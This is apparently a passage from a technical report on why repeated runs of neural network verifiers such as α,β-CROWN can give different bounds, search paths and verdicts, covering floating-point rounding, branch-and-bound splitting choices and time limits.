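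PyTorch doesn't guarantee repeatable results by default for the operations on the list, though a given call may still return the same bits every time. A fully connected ReLU network would avoid most of these operations, but a convolutional network probably can't. A single operation with varying results is enough to introduce a difference that the tuning then acts on.

### How tuning enlarges or shrinks the difference

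A tiny difference can first grow when the verifier chooses a starting slope. By default, auto_LiRPA starts each lower line with slope 0 or 1, depending on the slope of the upper line. Its documentation gives the threshold as 1, but this is presumably an error for 1/2, because the upper slope u/(u − l) is always below 1 for an unstable neuron. With a threshold of 1/2, where u equals −l, the rule picks the lower line that leaves the smaller area under the graph.

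In the example, both ranges are exactly [−1, 1], so both upper slopes are exactly 1/2, both lower slopes start at 0, and the bound is c without any tuning. If the same two neurons were deeper in a network, rounding could make one upper limit 1.0000001. That neuron's lower slope would then start at 1 while the other's started at 0, and the bound before tuning would drop from c to c − 1. auto_LiRPA's alternative "same-slope" setting avoids this jump by giving the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which changes smoothly with the range.

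Gradient steps can also magnify a difference. Suppose tuning uses plain steps of 0.1 in exact decimal arithmetic and treats the gradient as zero when the slopes are equal. Two runs start with α₂ = 0, but one has α₁ = 1 and the other has α₁ = 0.9999999.

| After step | Bound in the first run | Bound in the second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000009 |
| 6 | 0.0000010 | −0.1999989 |
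| 7 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000009 |
| 100 | 0.0000010 | −0.1999989 |

At step 5, the first run reaches the point where the slopes are equal. Its gradient is zero there, so it stays. The second run misses that point by 10⁻⁷, so its gradient is not zero and the next full step overshoots. It then jumps back and forth until the run ends. The starting difference of 10⁻⁷ leads to a difference of 0.2 in the final bound.

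Adam, auto_LiRPA's default optimizer, can have a similar effect even when a gradient is close to zero. It divides each step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so on the first step a gradient of 0.000001 moves a slope almost as far as a gradient of 1. If rounding makes a tiny gradient positive in one run and negative in the other, that step moves the slope in opposite directions in the two runs, each time by nearly the full learning rate. The bound barely depends on that slope at that point, but the two runs then continue from different slopes.

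Three settings limit or alter the effect:

- The learning rate shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per step. Starting from the default of 0.1 that MathWorks lists, it is about 0.0135 at the hundredth step. That reduces overshooting, but a step of 0.0135 is still thousands of times wider than the gap of 10⁻⁶ that the example needs to hit.
- The program keeps the best bound it has found instead of the last one. In the table above, this would give the second run 0.0000009, and both runs would verify. To save time the program starts keeping bounds only halfway through, so it can lose a good result from an early step.
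- Tuning can stop early if the bound hasn't improved for 10 iterations. A last-digit difference can decide whether an iteration counts as an improvement, so one run may stop while the other continues.

The optimization has less time to converge during branch and bound. MathWorks lists 50 steps per batch of subproblems, with learning rates of 0.01 for the slopes and 0.05 for the multipliers. The settings also vary between problems. GenBaB's *ml4acopf/config.yaml*, a published configuration for one benchmark, uses 200 initial steps with a learning rate of 0.2, a decay factor of 0.99 and a patience of 200. Because the patience equals the number of steps, the optimization effectively never stops early for lack of progress.

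Another setting controls how the program combines the bounds of a batch into the single number it maximizes. By default it adds them, so the gradient for each subproblem's own parameters doesn't depend on the other bounds. MathWorks' example of custom options uses the minimum instead, so only the subproblem with the lowest bound gets a gradient. If two bounds are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the program improves.

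Differences can also pass from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues point out that the ranges [l, u] in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones, and that tuning the ranges and slopes together can give a tighter bound than a linear-programming solver that works with fixed ranges. Because of this dependence, a changed slope alters the lines around later neurons. By default, auto_LiRPA keeps the ranges fixed and tunes only the final bound, but the α,β-CROWN team describes its verifier in Ladner and colleagues as optimising both jointly.

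Many small differences never grow, though. If rounding changes a neuron's weight from 0.00000001 to −0.00000001, the verifier switches from the lower line to the upper one, but it multiplies either line by almost zero. Similarly, if a neuron's range just crosses zero in one run, with l at −0.00000001, and l is 0.00000001 in the other, only the first run treats the neuron as unstable. But the default rule gives the neuron a starting slope of 1 in that run, which nearly matches the exact line.

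Tuning often reduces the differences between runs. According to Wang and colleagues, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers when the slopes and ranges are fixed, so a run cannot get stuck at a lower peak. They also prove that, for fixed ranges, the best slopes and multipliers reach the same optimum as the corresponding linear program. Two runs with the same ranges that come close to this optimum must therefore have nearly equal bounds. This guarantee does not hold when the ranges are tuned jointly, because the problem is no longer convex.

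The main papers don't measure how these effects balance on real networks. Xu et al. and Wang et al. report running times and branch counts averaged over many properties, not the spread between repeated runs of the same property.

### Different bounds and invalid bounds

In exact arithmetic, every slope between 0 and 1 and every multiplier of at least 0 gives a valid lower bound. Even if the gradients are inaccurate, the optimizer overshoots, or two runs finish with completely different parameters, no bound will exceed the true minimum. If one run gets −0.2 and another gets 0.0000009, the second has proved the property and the first has failed to prove it, so their disagreement doesn't suggest an error.

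This argument doesn't cover the arithmetic that evaluates the bound once the parameters are fixed. For example, if a neuron has l = −3 and u = 7, the slope of its upper line should be 0.7, but the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.69999999. At z = 7, the line with the rounded slope gives about 6.9999999, slightly below the neuron's true output of 7, so it is no longer an upper bound.

Rounding can also make the verifier accept a false property. Suppose the constant c in the two-neuron network is the sum of −2²⁴, −1, 2²⁴ and 0.5. The exact total is −0.5, so f(0) is negative and the property fails. Adding from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic loses the −1 and gives 0.5. With equal slopes, the verifier then computes a bound of 0.5 and reports that the property holds. Adding the two large numbers first gives −0.5 and a valid bound.

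Real errors are normally much smaller. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses the standard model of rounding error, which limits each operation's relative error and allows a tiny absolute error for results close to zero. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the total error is at most roughly n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. With 3,072 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the limit is about 0.0018. The actual error is usually far smaller because individual errors partly cancel, but only the worst-case figure can support a proof. A lower bound of 0.0137 would stay positive after subtracting 0.0018, but a lower bound of 0.0000005 would not.

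Murray writes that most methods for verifying robustness assume exact real arithmetic, with a few exceptions. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) shows that someone can systematically exploit verifiers that neglect rounding, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports that the limits of floating-point arithmetic invalidate the guarantees of several prominent certification methods. Both papers describe deliberate searches for failures, so they show that false guarantees exist but not how often they arise in ordinary use.

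### Rounding outward

The standard remedy is outward rounding, which *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between them. In the example with slope 0.7, it would store the next 32-bit number above 0.7, and the upper line would stay above the graph.

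Even with outward rounding, results can depend on the order of addition. Slides by the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2025) illustrate this with 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart.

| Order | Ordinary result | Interval with outward rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 exactly |

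The exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, lies in both intervals. Two runs with outward rounding can therefore produce different bounds, and one run may verify a property that the other does not, but both sets of bounds are valid for the network in exact arithmetic.

This protection requires the program to calculate lower and upper limits separately, which takes extra arithmetic. The intervals also widen with every operation, so a tool may return "unknown" for a property with a very small margin that ordinary arithmetic would have verified. Switching to 64-bit numbers makes the widening negligible for most purposes, but it needs more memory and usually more time. Murray instead subtracts proven error limits from the margin. Certification remained practical in his tests, although he studied a simpler method based on how fast a network's output can change.

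Soundness under floating-point rounding also takes more programming on a GPU, because the usual matrix libraries round to nearest. GPUPoly's developers claim this soundness for their verifier, a GPU extension of the earlier DeepPoly. They wrote it directly in CUDA C++, which Xu and colleagues note makes it hard to obtain the gradients that α-CROWN needs for tuning. PyRAT came third at VNN-COMP 2026 on a machine with a GPU, but its claim of floating-point soundness is limited to the CPU and would not cover any bounds it computed on that GPU.

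Continental's slides go further and state that no existing verifier is floating-point sound. The disagreement is partly about what the term means. Continental requires the result to hold for the network in its deployment environment, so a tool can round outward correctly and still not qualify. For example, a deployed network that adds 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right outputs 2⁵³, which lies outside the second interval in the table.

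α,β-CROWN appears not to round outward at all. Its team's description in Ladner and colleagues doesn't mention directed rounding, and neither auto_LiRPA's options nor those that MathWorks documents include a setting for it. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that a verifier of this type never returns "verified" for a false property, the statement therefore holds for the method in exact arithmetic, not automatically for the program on a GPU.

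Because α and β can be chosen freely, a tool could tune them in fast, ordinary arithmetic, where errors only affect how tight the bound is, and then evaluate the final bound once with outward rounding. This would take less computation than rounding outward throughout. The tool would also have to recompute the ranges [l, u] with outward rounding, since the bound relies on them.

Without such a step, the safety of a "verified" answer depends on how far the accepted bounds lie above zero. auto_LiRPA lets the calling program stop tuning as soon as a bound passes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, a subproblem can pass with a bound barely above zero, even if further tuning would have raised it considerably. A slightly higher threshold leaves room for rounding errors but requires more tuning and more splits, and the result is a proof only if the threshold is at least as large as the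 worst-case error.

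## How the branch-and-bound search takes a different path

When its first bounds can't settle a property, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into subproblems. It then uses the numbers it computes to decide which subproblems to work on next, which neuron to split, and whether a subproblem is finished. If two runs differ in the last digit of a bound, they usually still make the same decisions. When the difference does change a decision, the runs go on to work on different subproblems.

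### The loop

Wang and colleagues give the search as pseudocode. The simplified version below picks subproblems by the rule in De Palma and colleagues' *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021).

```
open = [the whole problem]
while open is not empty:
    if time has run out: return "unknown"
    batch = the n open subproblems with the lowest bounds   # ORDER
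    remove batch from open
    for each subproblem in batch:
        score its unstable neurons
        pick the neuron with the highest score              # CHOICE
        make two children: input >= 0 and input < 0
    bound all the children in parallel on the GPU
    if a tested input has F <= 0: return "violated"         # SIGN
    for each child:
        if its lower bound > 0: discard it                  # SIGN
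        otherwise: add it to open
return "verified"
```

The comments mark the places where a tiny numerical difference can become a discrete one.

When the program compares a subproblem's bound with zero, one run may discard a subproblem that the other has to split, as in the earlier example with a margin of one millionth. The extra work is often small, because the children usually have higher bounds than their parent, and the second run may then need only two extra subproblems. The program also tests for counterexamples by running the network on the input where the linear bound is lowest. If F(x) is near zero there, rounding can change its sign, and therefore whether the input counts as a violation.

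Splitting on a different neuron can have a much larger effect, because everything below that point in the tree changes. If this happens at the first split, the two searches may share only the original problem.

When more subproblems are open than fit into a batch, a last-digit difference can change the search order by deciding which of two subproblems gets the last place in the batch. De Palma and colleagues used batches of 100 to 1,600. If the property holds, the other subproblem is processed later, and the total number of subproblems stays the same, provided that each one's bound and split depend on nothing outside it. If the property fails, the search stops at the first counterexample, so the order can greatly affect the total.

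*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small tree. The original problem has a bound of −2.7, and its two children have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. A layer-by-layer search splits both children. The paper's method continues from the child with −2.65 and finds a counterexample below it, which saves two visits to subproblems. On 552 problems, the paper reports speedups of up to 24.7 times over existing verifiers. The method reorders the search deliberately, so these figures indicate how much order can matter but don't measure how much rounding changes the order.

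Once two searches have diverged, they can start to round differently. When fewer than n subproblems are open, Wang and colleagues' program shrinks the batch to fit. Two runs with different numbers of open subproblems then process batches of different sizes, and the batch size can affect how a GPU divides up its sums. So one nondeterministic operation early in a run can change the rounding later, even in operations that always give identical results for identical batches.

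### How the verifier scores neurons

Verifiers choose which neuron to split on by estimating the benefit of each split. Splitting on every neuron, bounding both children, and keeping the best split would be ideal, but it takes far too long with thousands of unstable neurons.

BaBSR, a widely used rule, scores every neuron with a single backward pass through the network. Take an unstable neuron with input range [l, u] and bias b (the constant added to its weighted sum), and let λ be minus its weight in the expression for the margin. De Palma and colleagues give the score as

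s = | max(0, λb) − uλb/(u − l) + ul·max(0, λ)/(u − l) |.

The first term estimates the neuron's contribution after the split, when it is exactly linear, and the other two describe its contribution under the current lines. If the bias is zero, the score is λ times −ul/(u − l) when λ is positive and zero otherwise. The quantity −ul/(u − l) is the height of the upper line at z = 0, where the line is furthest above the ReLU. If the best score falls below a threshold, BaBSR switches to a backup score, this gap multiplied by the weight. Rounding can also move the best score across the threshold and so change which score BaBSR uses.

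Exact ties are easy to produce. In the two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + c from the previous section, both neurons have positive weights and no bias, so their scores and backup scores are all zero. A fixed rule, such as taking the neuron with the lower number, would break the tie the same way on every run. It would not help with near ties, such as scores of 1.000001 and 1.000000, because the scores are not equal.

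Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced, adds a second stage. It uses cheap scores to draw up a shortlist, with up to two neurons from each layer, then computes real bounds for both children of each candidate. It picks the candidate whose worse child has the highest bound:

chosen neuron = argmax over candidates of min(bound of child 1, bound of child 2).

α,β-CROWN by default uses a variant called kFSB. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, BaBSR proposes the k highest-scoring neurons and an FSB-style comparison selects one of them. MathWorks gives the default k as 3, while GenBaB's configuration for one benchmark sets it to 200. Near ties can therefore matter twice, at the edge of the shortlist and in the final comparison. A longer shortlist makes it less likely that rounding excludes a good neuron, but each split takes longer.

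These scores are defined for ReLU neurons. The vision transformers in the ship queries also contain other nonlinear functions. For those, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) estimates the bound after each possible split with a shortcut that carries the linear bounds directly back to the input. The verifier still compares computed numbers and takes the largest.

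The simplest rule for splitting the input box, which Li and colleagues describe as cutting the longest edge, is much less sensitive to rounding. Edge lengths depend only on earlier cuts, not on any bound from the GPU, so rounding in the bounds can't change which edge the program cuts.

The choice of neuron strongly affects the size of the tree. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 509,609 branches with the BaBSR rule and 208,018 with FSB. This comparison is between two rules, not two runs of one rule, so it does not measure how often rounding changes a choice. Even if rounding changed only one choice in a million, a search with 208,018 choices would have about a 19% chance of containing at least one changed choice.

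### A constructed search that takes 3 or 7 subproblems

The following network is constructed to make one near tie matter. It has three inputs x, y and v, each between −1 and 1, and two unstable neurons, A = ReLU(x + y) and B = ReLU(2v). The margin is

F = 2.5 + y + v − A − B.

The true minimum of F is 0.5, so the property holds. Neurons A and B both have the range [−2, 2] and a negative weight, so the verifier replaces them with their upper lines, (x + y + 2)/2 for A and v + 1 for B. This gives F ≥ 0.5 + (y − x)/2, which drops to −0.5 at x = 1, y = −1, so the verifier has to split.

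Splitting A works immediately because the bound is at least 0.5 in both branches. Where x + y ≥ 0, A equals x + y and the bound becomes 1.5 − x. Where x + y < 0, A is zero and the bound becomes 1.5 + y.

Splitting B doesn't help. The bound becomes 1.5 + (y − x)/2 − v in one half and 1.5 + (y − x)/2 + v in the other, and both have a minimum of −0.5. The β multipliers can't raise either minimum, because the point where it occurs already lies inside the corresponding half. The verifier then has to split A in each half.

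BaBSR gives both neurons a score of exactly 1, and rounding would not change that in a network this small. Suppose instead that A and B are deep in a larger network, where their ranges come from long sums, and that the scores from two runs differ in the seventh digit.

| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of A | 1.000001 | 1.000000 |
| Score of B | 1.000000 | 1.000001 |
| Bound on the whole problem | −0.5 | −0.5 |
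| Neuron split first | A | B |
| Bounds of the two children | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| Bounds after splitting A in both halves | not needed | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Subproblems in total | 3 | 7 |
| Verdict | verified | verified |

With kFSB, both runs would take 3 subproblems, because both neurons would be on the shortlist and the second stage would choose A, with a bound of 0.5, over B, with a bound of −0.5. This protection can fail when more neurons tie than the shortlist can hold. Suppose the network has three neurons like B, each with its own input, and the constant is raised to 4.5. All four neurons then score 1, but the default shortlist has only three places. If rounding leaves A off, the verifier splits one of the others and gets a bound of −0.5 for both subproblems. A reaches the shortlist only after that split, so the run again takes 7 subproblems.

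### Restarts, batches and CPU workers

The attack that runs before the search is random by design. If each of its 64 default restarts has a 1% chance of finding a counterexample, all 64 fail with a probability of 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. With a new seed each time, roughly half the runs would report a violation within moments and the others would go on to branch and bound. A fixed seed gives every run the same starting points, but the paths from them may still differ because each step follows a gradient that a GPU may compute slightly differently from run to run.

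The batch size often depends on the GPU's memory. On a card with 24 gigabytes, Wang and colleagues used batches of 8 for a ResNet (a type of deep convolutional network) and up to 4,096 for smaller networks. They set the batch size for each model, and MathWorks also documents it as a fixed number. A program that fitted its batches to the free memory would choose a smaller batch whenever another process was using the card. This could change the rounding and would change the order of the search. With a batch size of one, the search always processes the subproblem with the lowest bound next, but with a batch size of 1,000 it processes many lower-priority subproblems at the same time.

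Work on the CPU can also add variation. If several workers take subproblems from a shared list, the order in which they process them depends on which worker finishes first. A time limit has a similar effect. For some small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues had 16 CPU threads tighten the neurons' ranges before the search, within 80% of the time allowed. A slower machine might finish fewer of these calculations and so start its search with looser ranges. MathWorks lists input-splitting settings that switch to a stronger bounding method or start a new attack after a set number of seconds, so their effect also depends on the machine's speed.

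### Mixed-integer solvers

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use mixed-integer programming. A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In verification, each unstable neuron gets a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its input, and the solver runs its own branch and bound over these variables. Ladner and colleagues note that some benchmarks require a licence for Gurobi, a commercial solver.

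Such solvers are known for performance variability. In *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, Lodi and Tramontani describe unexpected changes in performance after switching computing platforms, reordering the rows or columns of a model, or making another seemingly neutral change. The standard example is a problem called 10teams. Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) report in *When Solvers Get Moody* that the CPLEX solver finished it in 0.41 seconds without branching on a Linux system, but needed 41.39 seconds and 1,426 nodes (subproblems in the solver's tree) with identical settings on an AIX system.

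Adegbindin and colleagues ran 1,009 problems from a standard library 100 times each with the solver SCIP, using a new random seed for each run, one thread and a limit of four hours. Many problems were stable, but a minority varied enormously. On one, most runs finished in well under a minute but 11 ran out of time, and the number of nodes ranged from 2,837 to 3,794,640 across runs. Another was on the library's list of unsolved problems, but two of the 100 runs solved it, one in about two minutes and the other in almost three hours. Each new seed also shuffled the problem's variables and constraints, which disturbs a solver more than a change in a number's last digit, so rounding alone would probably produce spreads like these less often.

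Tied branching scores and floating-point comparisons can change the search path in a mixed-integer programming solver, as they can in the verifier's own loop. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) identifies another cause. The linear program that a solver starts from can have several optimal solutions, and each may offer different candidates for branching.

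*Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) points out that even a sequential, deterministic program can show performance variability. Such a program repeats its path exactly when its input is identical, but a small change in the input can lead it down a different path. Gurobi tells users that changing only the seed can also cause this variability. In α,β-CROWN, the integer program contains neuron ranges from the GPU. If those ranges differ in their last digits between runs, the solver receives a slightly different problem, and fixing its seed doesn't remove the difference.

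These results may not carry over to the verifier's loop above, partly because an optimizer discards subproblems by comparing them with the best solution so far. If it happens to find a good solution early, the whole tree can shrink. The verifier always compares subproblems with zero, and finding a counterexample ends its search.

MathWorks lists the seed and the deterministic mode as separate settings, and the seed covers only a small part of the variation.

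| Source of variation | Does the verifier's seed control it? |
| --- | --- |
| Starting points of the attack | Yes, if the program draws its random numbers in the same order |
| Rounding in bounds, scores and gradients | No |
| Batch size fitted to free memory | No |
| Speed and finishing order of CPU workers | No |
| Tie-breaking in a mixed-integer solver | Only if it also sets the solver's own seed, and the integer program is identical |

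### Why every path leads to the same verdict in exact arithmetic

Splitting a neuron divides a subproblem into two children, one where the value entering the neuron is at least zero and one where it is below zero. Every input in the parent falls in one of them, so the discarded and open subproblems together always cover the whole region. When none are open, every input lies in a discarded subproblem, whose bound proves that F is positive there. This holds whichever neurons the verifier split and in whatever order. A "verified" verdict is therefore true on every path, as is a "violated" verdict with a genuine counterexample, so two runs can't return both for the same property.

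Every search path ends with the same verdict. With N unstable neurons, the search can create at most 2^(N+1) − 1 subproblems, including 2^N in which it has split every unstable neuron. The constructed network has N = 2, so the second run's 7 subproblems were the worst case. In a fully split subproblem the network is linear, so an exact bound either proves the property there or yields an input that violates it.

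The argument needs several conditions, which real runs don't always meet:

- Every bound must be valid, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee. With an invalid bound, one path may wrongly discard a subproblem in which another path finds a counterexample.
- The program must demand a strictly positive bound. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode stops once the lowest bound reaches zero, although their property requires F to be greater than zero.
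- The bounds in fully split subproblems must be exact. Wang and colleagues' proof has the program search for a suitable step size until the multipliers converge, whereas a run with a fixed number of steps may stop short.
- The program must recognise subproblems that contain no inputs at all, which arise when a series of splits makes contradictory assumptions. Their bound can rise without limit, but poorly tuned multipliers may leave it below zero, and the verifier then keeps an empty subproblem open.
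- A finite number of splits must be enough. This is true of ReLU neurons, but no finite number of cuts makes a smooth function exactly linear. A search on such a network can go on forever if the lowest margin is exactly zero and no tested input hits the point where it occurs.
- Time and memory must last. With only 100 unstable neurons, 2^N is already about 10³⁰. Wang and colleagues' program also stops when its list of open subproblems grows too long, and they note that in most real cases it finishes or times out before it has split every unstable neuron.

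## How time limits turn differences in speed into different verdicts

A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", even if one more second would have completed the proof. Two runs can compute identical bounds, split the same neurons in the same order, and still return different verdicts because one was slower. A time limit can turn "verified" or "violated" into "unknown", but it can't turn "verified" into "violated" or the reverse.

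### What the clock measures

At VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and the rules cap the sum of a benchmark's limits at six hours. ACAS Xu has 186 queries, so each gets 116 seconds, although Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days. With twice as many queries, each would get 58 seconds, and some verdicts could change even though the networks and properties stayed the same.

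A run also needs time to load its libraries, prepare the GPU and read its files before it can compute a bound. The organisers measure this startup time by running each tool on trivial networks. They take the shortest time as the tool's overhead and adjust its time limits accordingly. The 2026 overheads range from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, with 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN.

Start-up time matters most when the limit is short. The safeNLP benchmark, which tests sentence classifiers, allows 20 seconds per query. Without the adjustment, α,β-CROWN would lose 5.6 seconds, or 28% of the limit, to starting up, and a query that needs 16 seconds of work would run out of time. The adjustment uses one number per tool, so it doesn't cover variation between starts. If a start takes 8 seconds instead of 5.6, the extra 2.4 seconds are 12% of a 20-second limit but 0.24% of a 1,000-second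 limit. α,β-CROWN didn't lose any safeNLP verdicts to this variation in 2026, since it solved all 1,080 queries.

Outside the competition, the time limit may cover a different part of the run. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check simplified versions of networks, applies its 45-second limit only to the branch-and-bound phase. CTRAIN's *abCROWN*, a Python interface to the verifier, passes it a limit of 600 seconds by default and starts its own timer only after reading the property file. An outer program kills the whole process at 1.2 times the limit. If the verifier checks the time only between batches, as in the pseudocode in the previous section, a batch that starts at 599 seconds can still complete a proof after the limit. Two laboratories that both report a 600-second limit may therefore have allowed different amounts of work.

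The same work also takes longer on a busy machine. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports this for MIPplanet, a verifier that relies on the solver Gurobi. Each property ran on one core with one thread. On a 20-core machine, MIPplanet took much less time on average to prove the same properties when about 4 cores were working in parallel and the rest were idle than when 16 were working. The paper's experiments always used 16 cores, which keeps its comparisons between methods fair, but someone who repeats one of them on a less busy machine may still get different times.

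A different machine may need a different limit. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) reused benchmarks from VNN-COMP, whose limits ranged from 30 seconds to more than 20 minutes, on a workstation with an RTX 4090 GPU. Its authors chose 900 seconds per query after trying several limits, because the verifiers then scored about as well as they had in the 2022 competition. Matching total scores is reasonable for comparing tools, but it doesn't ensure that the same queries are solved.

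### A model of two runs near the limit

Suppose someone repeats a query many times on the same machine, and the logarithm of the running time follows a normal distribution. Let m be the median running time and s the standard deviation of the logarithm. An s of 0.05 means that about two thirds of the runs take within 5% of the median. A run finishes before the limit T with probability

p = Φ(ln(T/m)/s),

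where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Two independent runs disagree if one finishes and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

With a limit of 1,000 seconds, a median of 950 seconds and an assumed s of 0.05, ln(1000/950) is 0.0513, and dividing by s gives 1.03. The probability p is then about 0.85, so two runs disagree about 26% of the time. The table shows how the disagreement rate changes with the median and with a larger spread.

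| Median running time | Chance of finishing, s = 0.05 | Chance that two runs disagree, s = 0.05 | Chance that two runs disagree, s = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 s | almost 100% | almost 0% | 0.05% |
| 800 s | almost 100% | less than 0.001% | 23% |
| 900 s | 98% | 3.4% | 42% |
| 950 s | 85% | 26% | 48% |
| 1,000 s | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,050 s | 16% | 27% | 48% |
| 1,100 s | 3% | 5.5% | 43% |

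With the smaller spread, only queries whose usual runtime is within about 10% of the limit are at risk of changing verdict. With the larger spread, even a query that usually takes 800 seconds gets different verdicts in almost a quarter of all pairs of runs. The result depends heavily on s, and the values of s used here are assumed, not measured.

The model also assumes that the two running times are independent. If heat slows the GPU by 6% for a whole afternoon, every query that normally takes between about 943 and 1,000 seconds misses the limit. Verdicts then change in clusters, and an engineer who repeats the benchmark the next morning may see many changes at once or none.

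A normal distribution suits small fluctuations in speed better than changes in the search path, which can multiply the work. One of the integer programs in the previous section usually took well under a minute, but 11 of its 100 runs exceeded four hours. The formula 2p(1 − p) still applies because it depends only on p, not on the shape of the distribution. With p = 0.89, two runs disagree about 20% of the time, even though the typical run finishes hundreds of times faster than the limit.

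For a sound verifier, one "verified" verdict is enough, however many other runs time out. An engineer can therefore rerun a query that timed out. If each run has an 85% chance of finishing within the limit, the chance that at least one of three independent runs finishes is 99.7%. But if researchers rerun only their own tool's timeouts, the comparison favors their tool. And if rounding sometimes lets an invalid bound through, each rerun is another chance for a false "verified".

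### The queries that are exposed

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark gives an idea of how often timeouts occur. Its proposer trained six image classifiers with methods that make networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
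| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy is normally the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, so a timeout counts against the network. In the first two rows, the narrower network leads by 5.76 percentage points, but the wider one's timeout rate is 7.75 points higher. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy.

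These figures don't predict how many verdicts would change in a second run. A benchmark of 10,000 queries could have 1,433 that need several days each, while the rest finish in seconds. Its timeout rate would be 14.33%, but two runs would agree on every query. In another benchmark of the same size, 100 queries could each have a median runtime of 950 seconds, while the rest finish in seconds. With s = 0.05, about 15 queries would time out per run, or 0.15%, but two runs would disagree on about 26.

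The number of verdicts that change between two runs depends on how many queries have median running times close to the limit. Two runs disagree on a query when the limit falls between their running times. In the model, the logarithms of those times differ by 1.13 × s on average, so the expected number of changed verdicts is about 1.13 × s × d, where d is the number of queries per unit of ln m around the limit. For example, if 100 queries have medians spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 905 to 1,105 seconds, d is about 500, and with s = 0.05 two runs disagree on roughly 28 of them.

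The published description of the benchmark is too coarse for this calculation. It sorts the queries into those that took up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and those that timed out, so a query that finished after 101 seconds is in the same group as one that finished after 999. A count of the queries that took between 900 and 1,000 seconds would help, but some of the queries that timed out would have finished soon after the limit, and only runs with a longer limit can identify them.

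Running times often cluster far from the limit. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where each query has a 100-second limit, α,β-CROWN left 40 of 200 queries unsolved in 2026. Most of the running times Ladner and colleagues list for the solved queries are around 1, 2.5 or 19 seconds. Even with a large spread of s = 0.5, a query with a median of 19 seconds would exceed the limit only about once in 2,000 runs.

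Other tools have a less favourable distribution of solving times. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on neural networks written as C programs, with a limit of 900 seconds. Correct verdicts were spread fairly uniformly across that period. If the spread were perfectly even, a tenth of them would come in the last 90 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive results were timeouts, but almost a third came within the first few seconds, and it is not clear that extra time would have changed those.

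A verification log should record why a run returned "unknown". CTRAIN returns "unknown" whether the verifier reaches no conclusion, the program crashes or the outer time limit kills the process. Someone who repeats such a run can't tell from the verdict alone whether a faster machine would help. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports timeouts separately (1% to 5% of instances in its main results) and excludes them from its robustness statistics. If a rerun changes which instances finish, it also changes which ones are included in those statistics.

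### What repeated runs have found

The clearest published example of a changed result comes from *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for networks whose input can change arbitrarily in a few pixels. Repeating one experiment with the same settings changed the totals for both tools compared.

| Tool | Verified in the first run | Verified in the repeated run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FocusBranch | 15 | 18 |
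| CoVerD+top-t-GP | 18 | 12 |

Repeating the runs reversed the ranking. At least three verdicts changed for FocusBranch and at least six for its rival. The true counts could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel in the totals.

Both tools time a sample of bound computations and use the measurements to plan how to split the problem. When several plans are almost equally fast, timing noise determines which one the tool chooses. *FocusBranch* calls this the most likely explanation, since repeated runs almost always started in the same way and computed bounds at about the same speed. Timing noise can therefore change the search long before the time limit. A later version of FocusBranch replaces the timing samples with fitted formulas, which makes its plan deterministic. The example comes from only one repetition of one experiment, so it can't show how often such changes occur,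 and it doesn't test α,β-CROWN.

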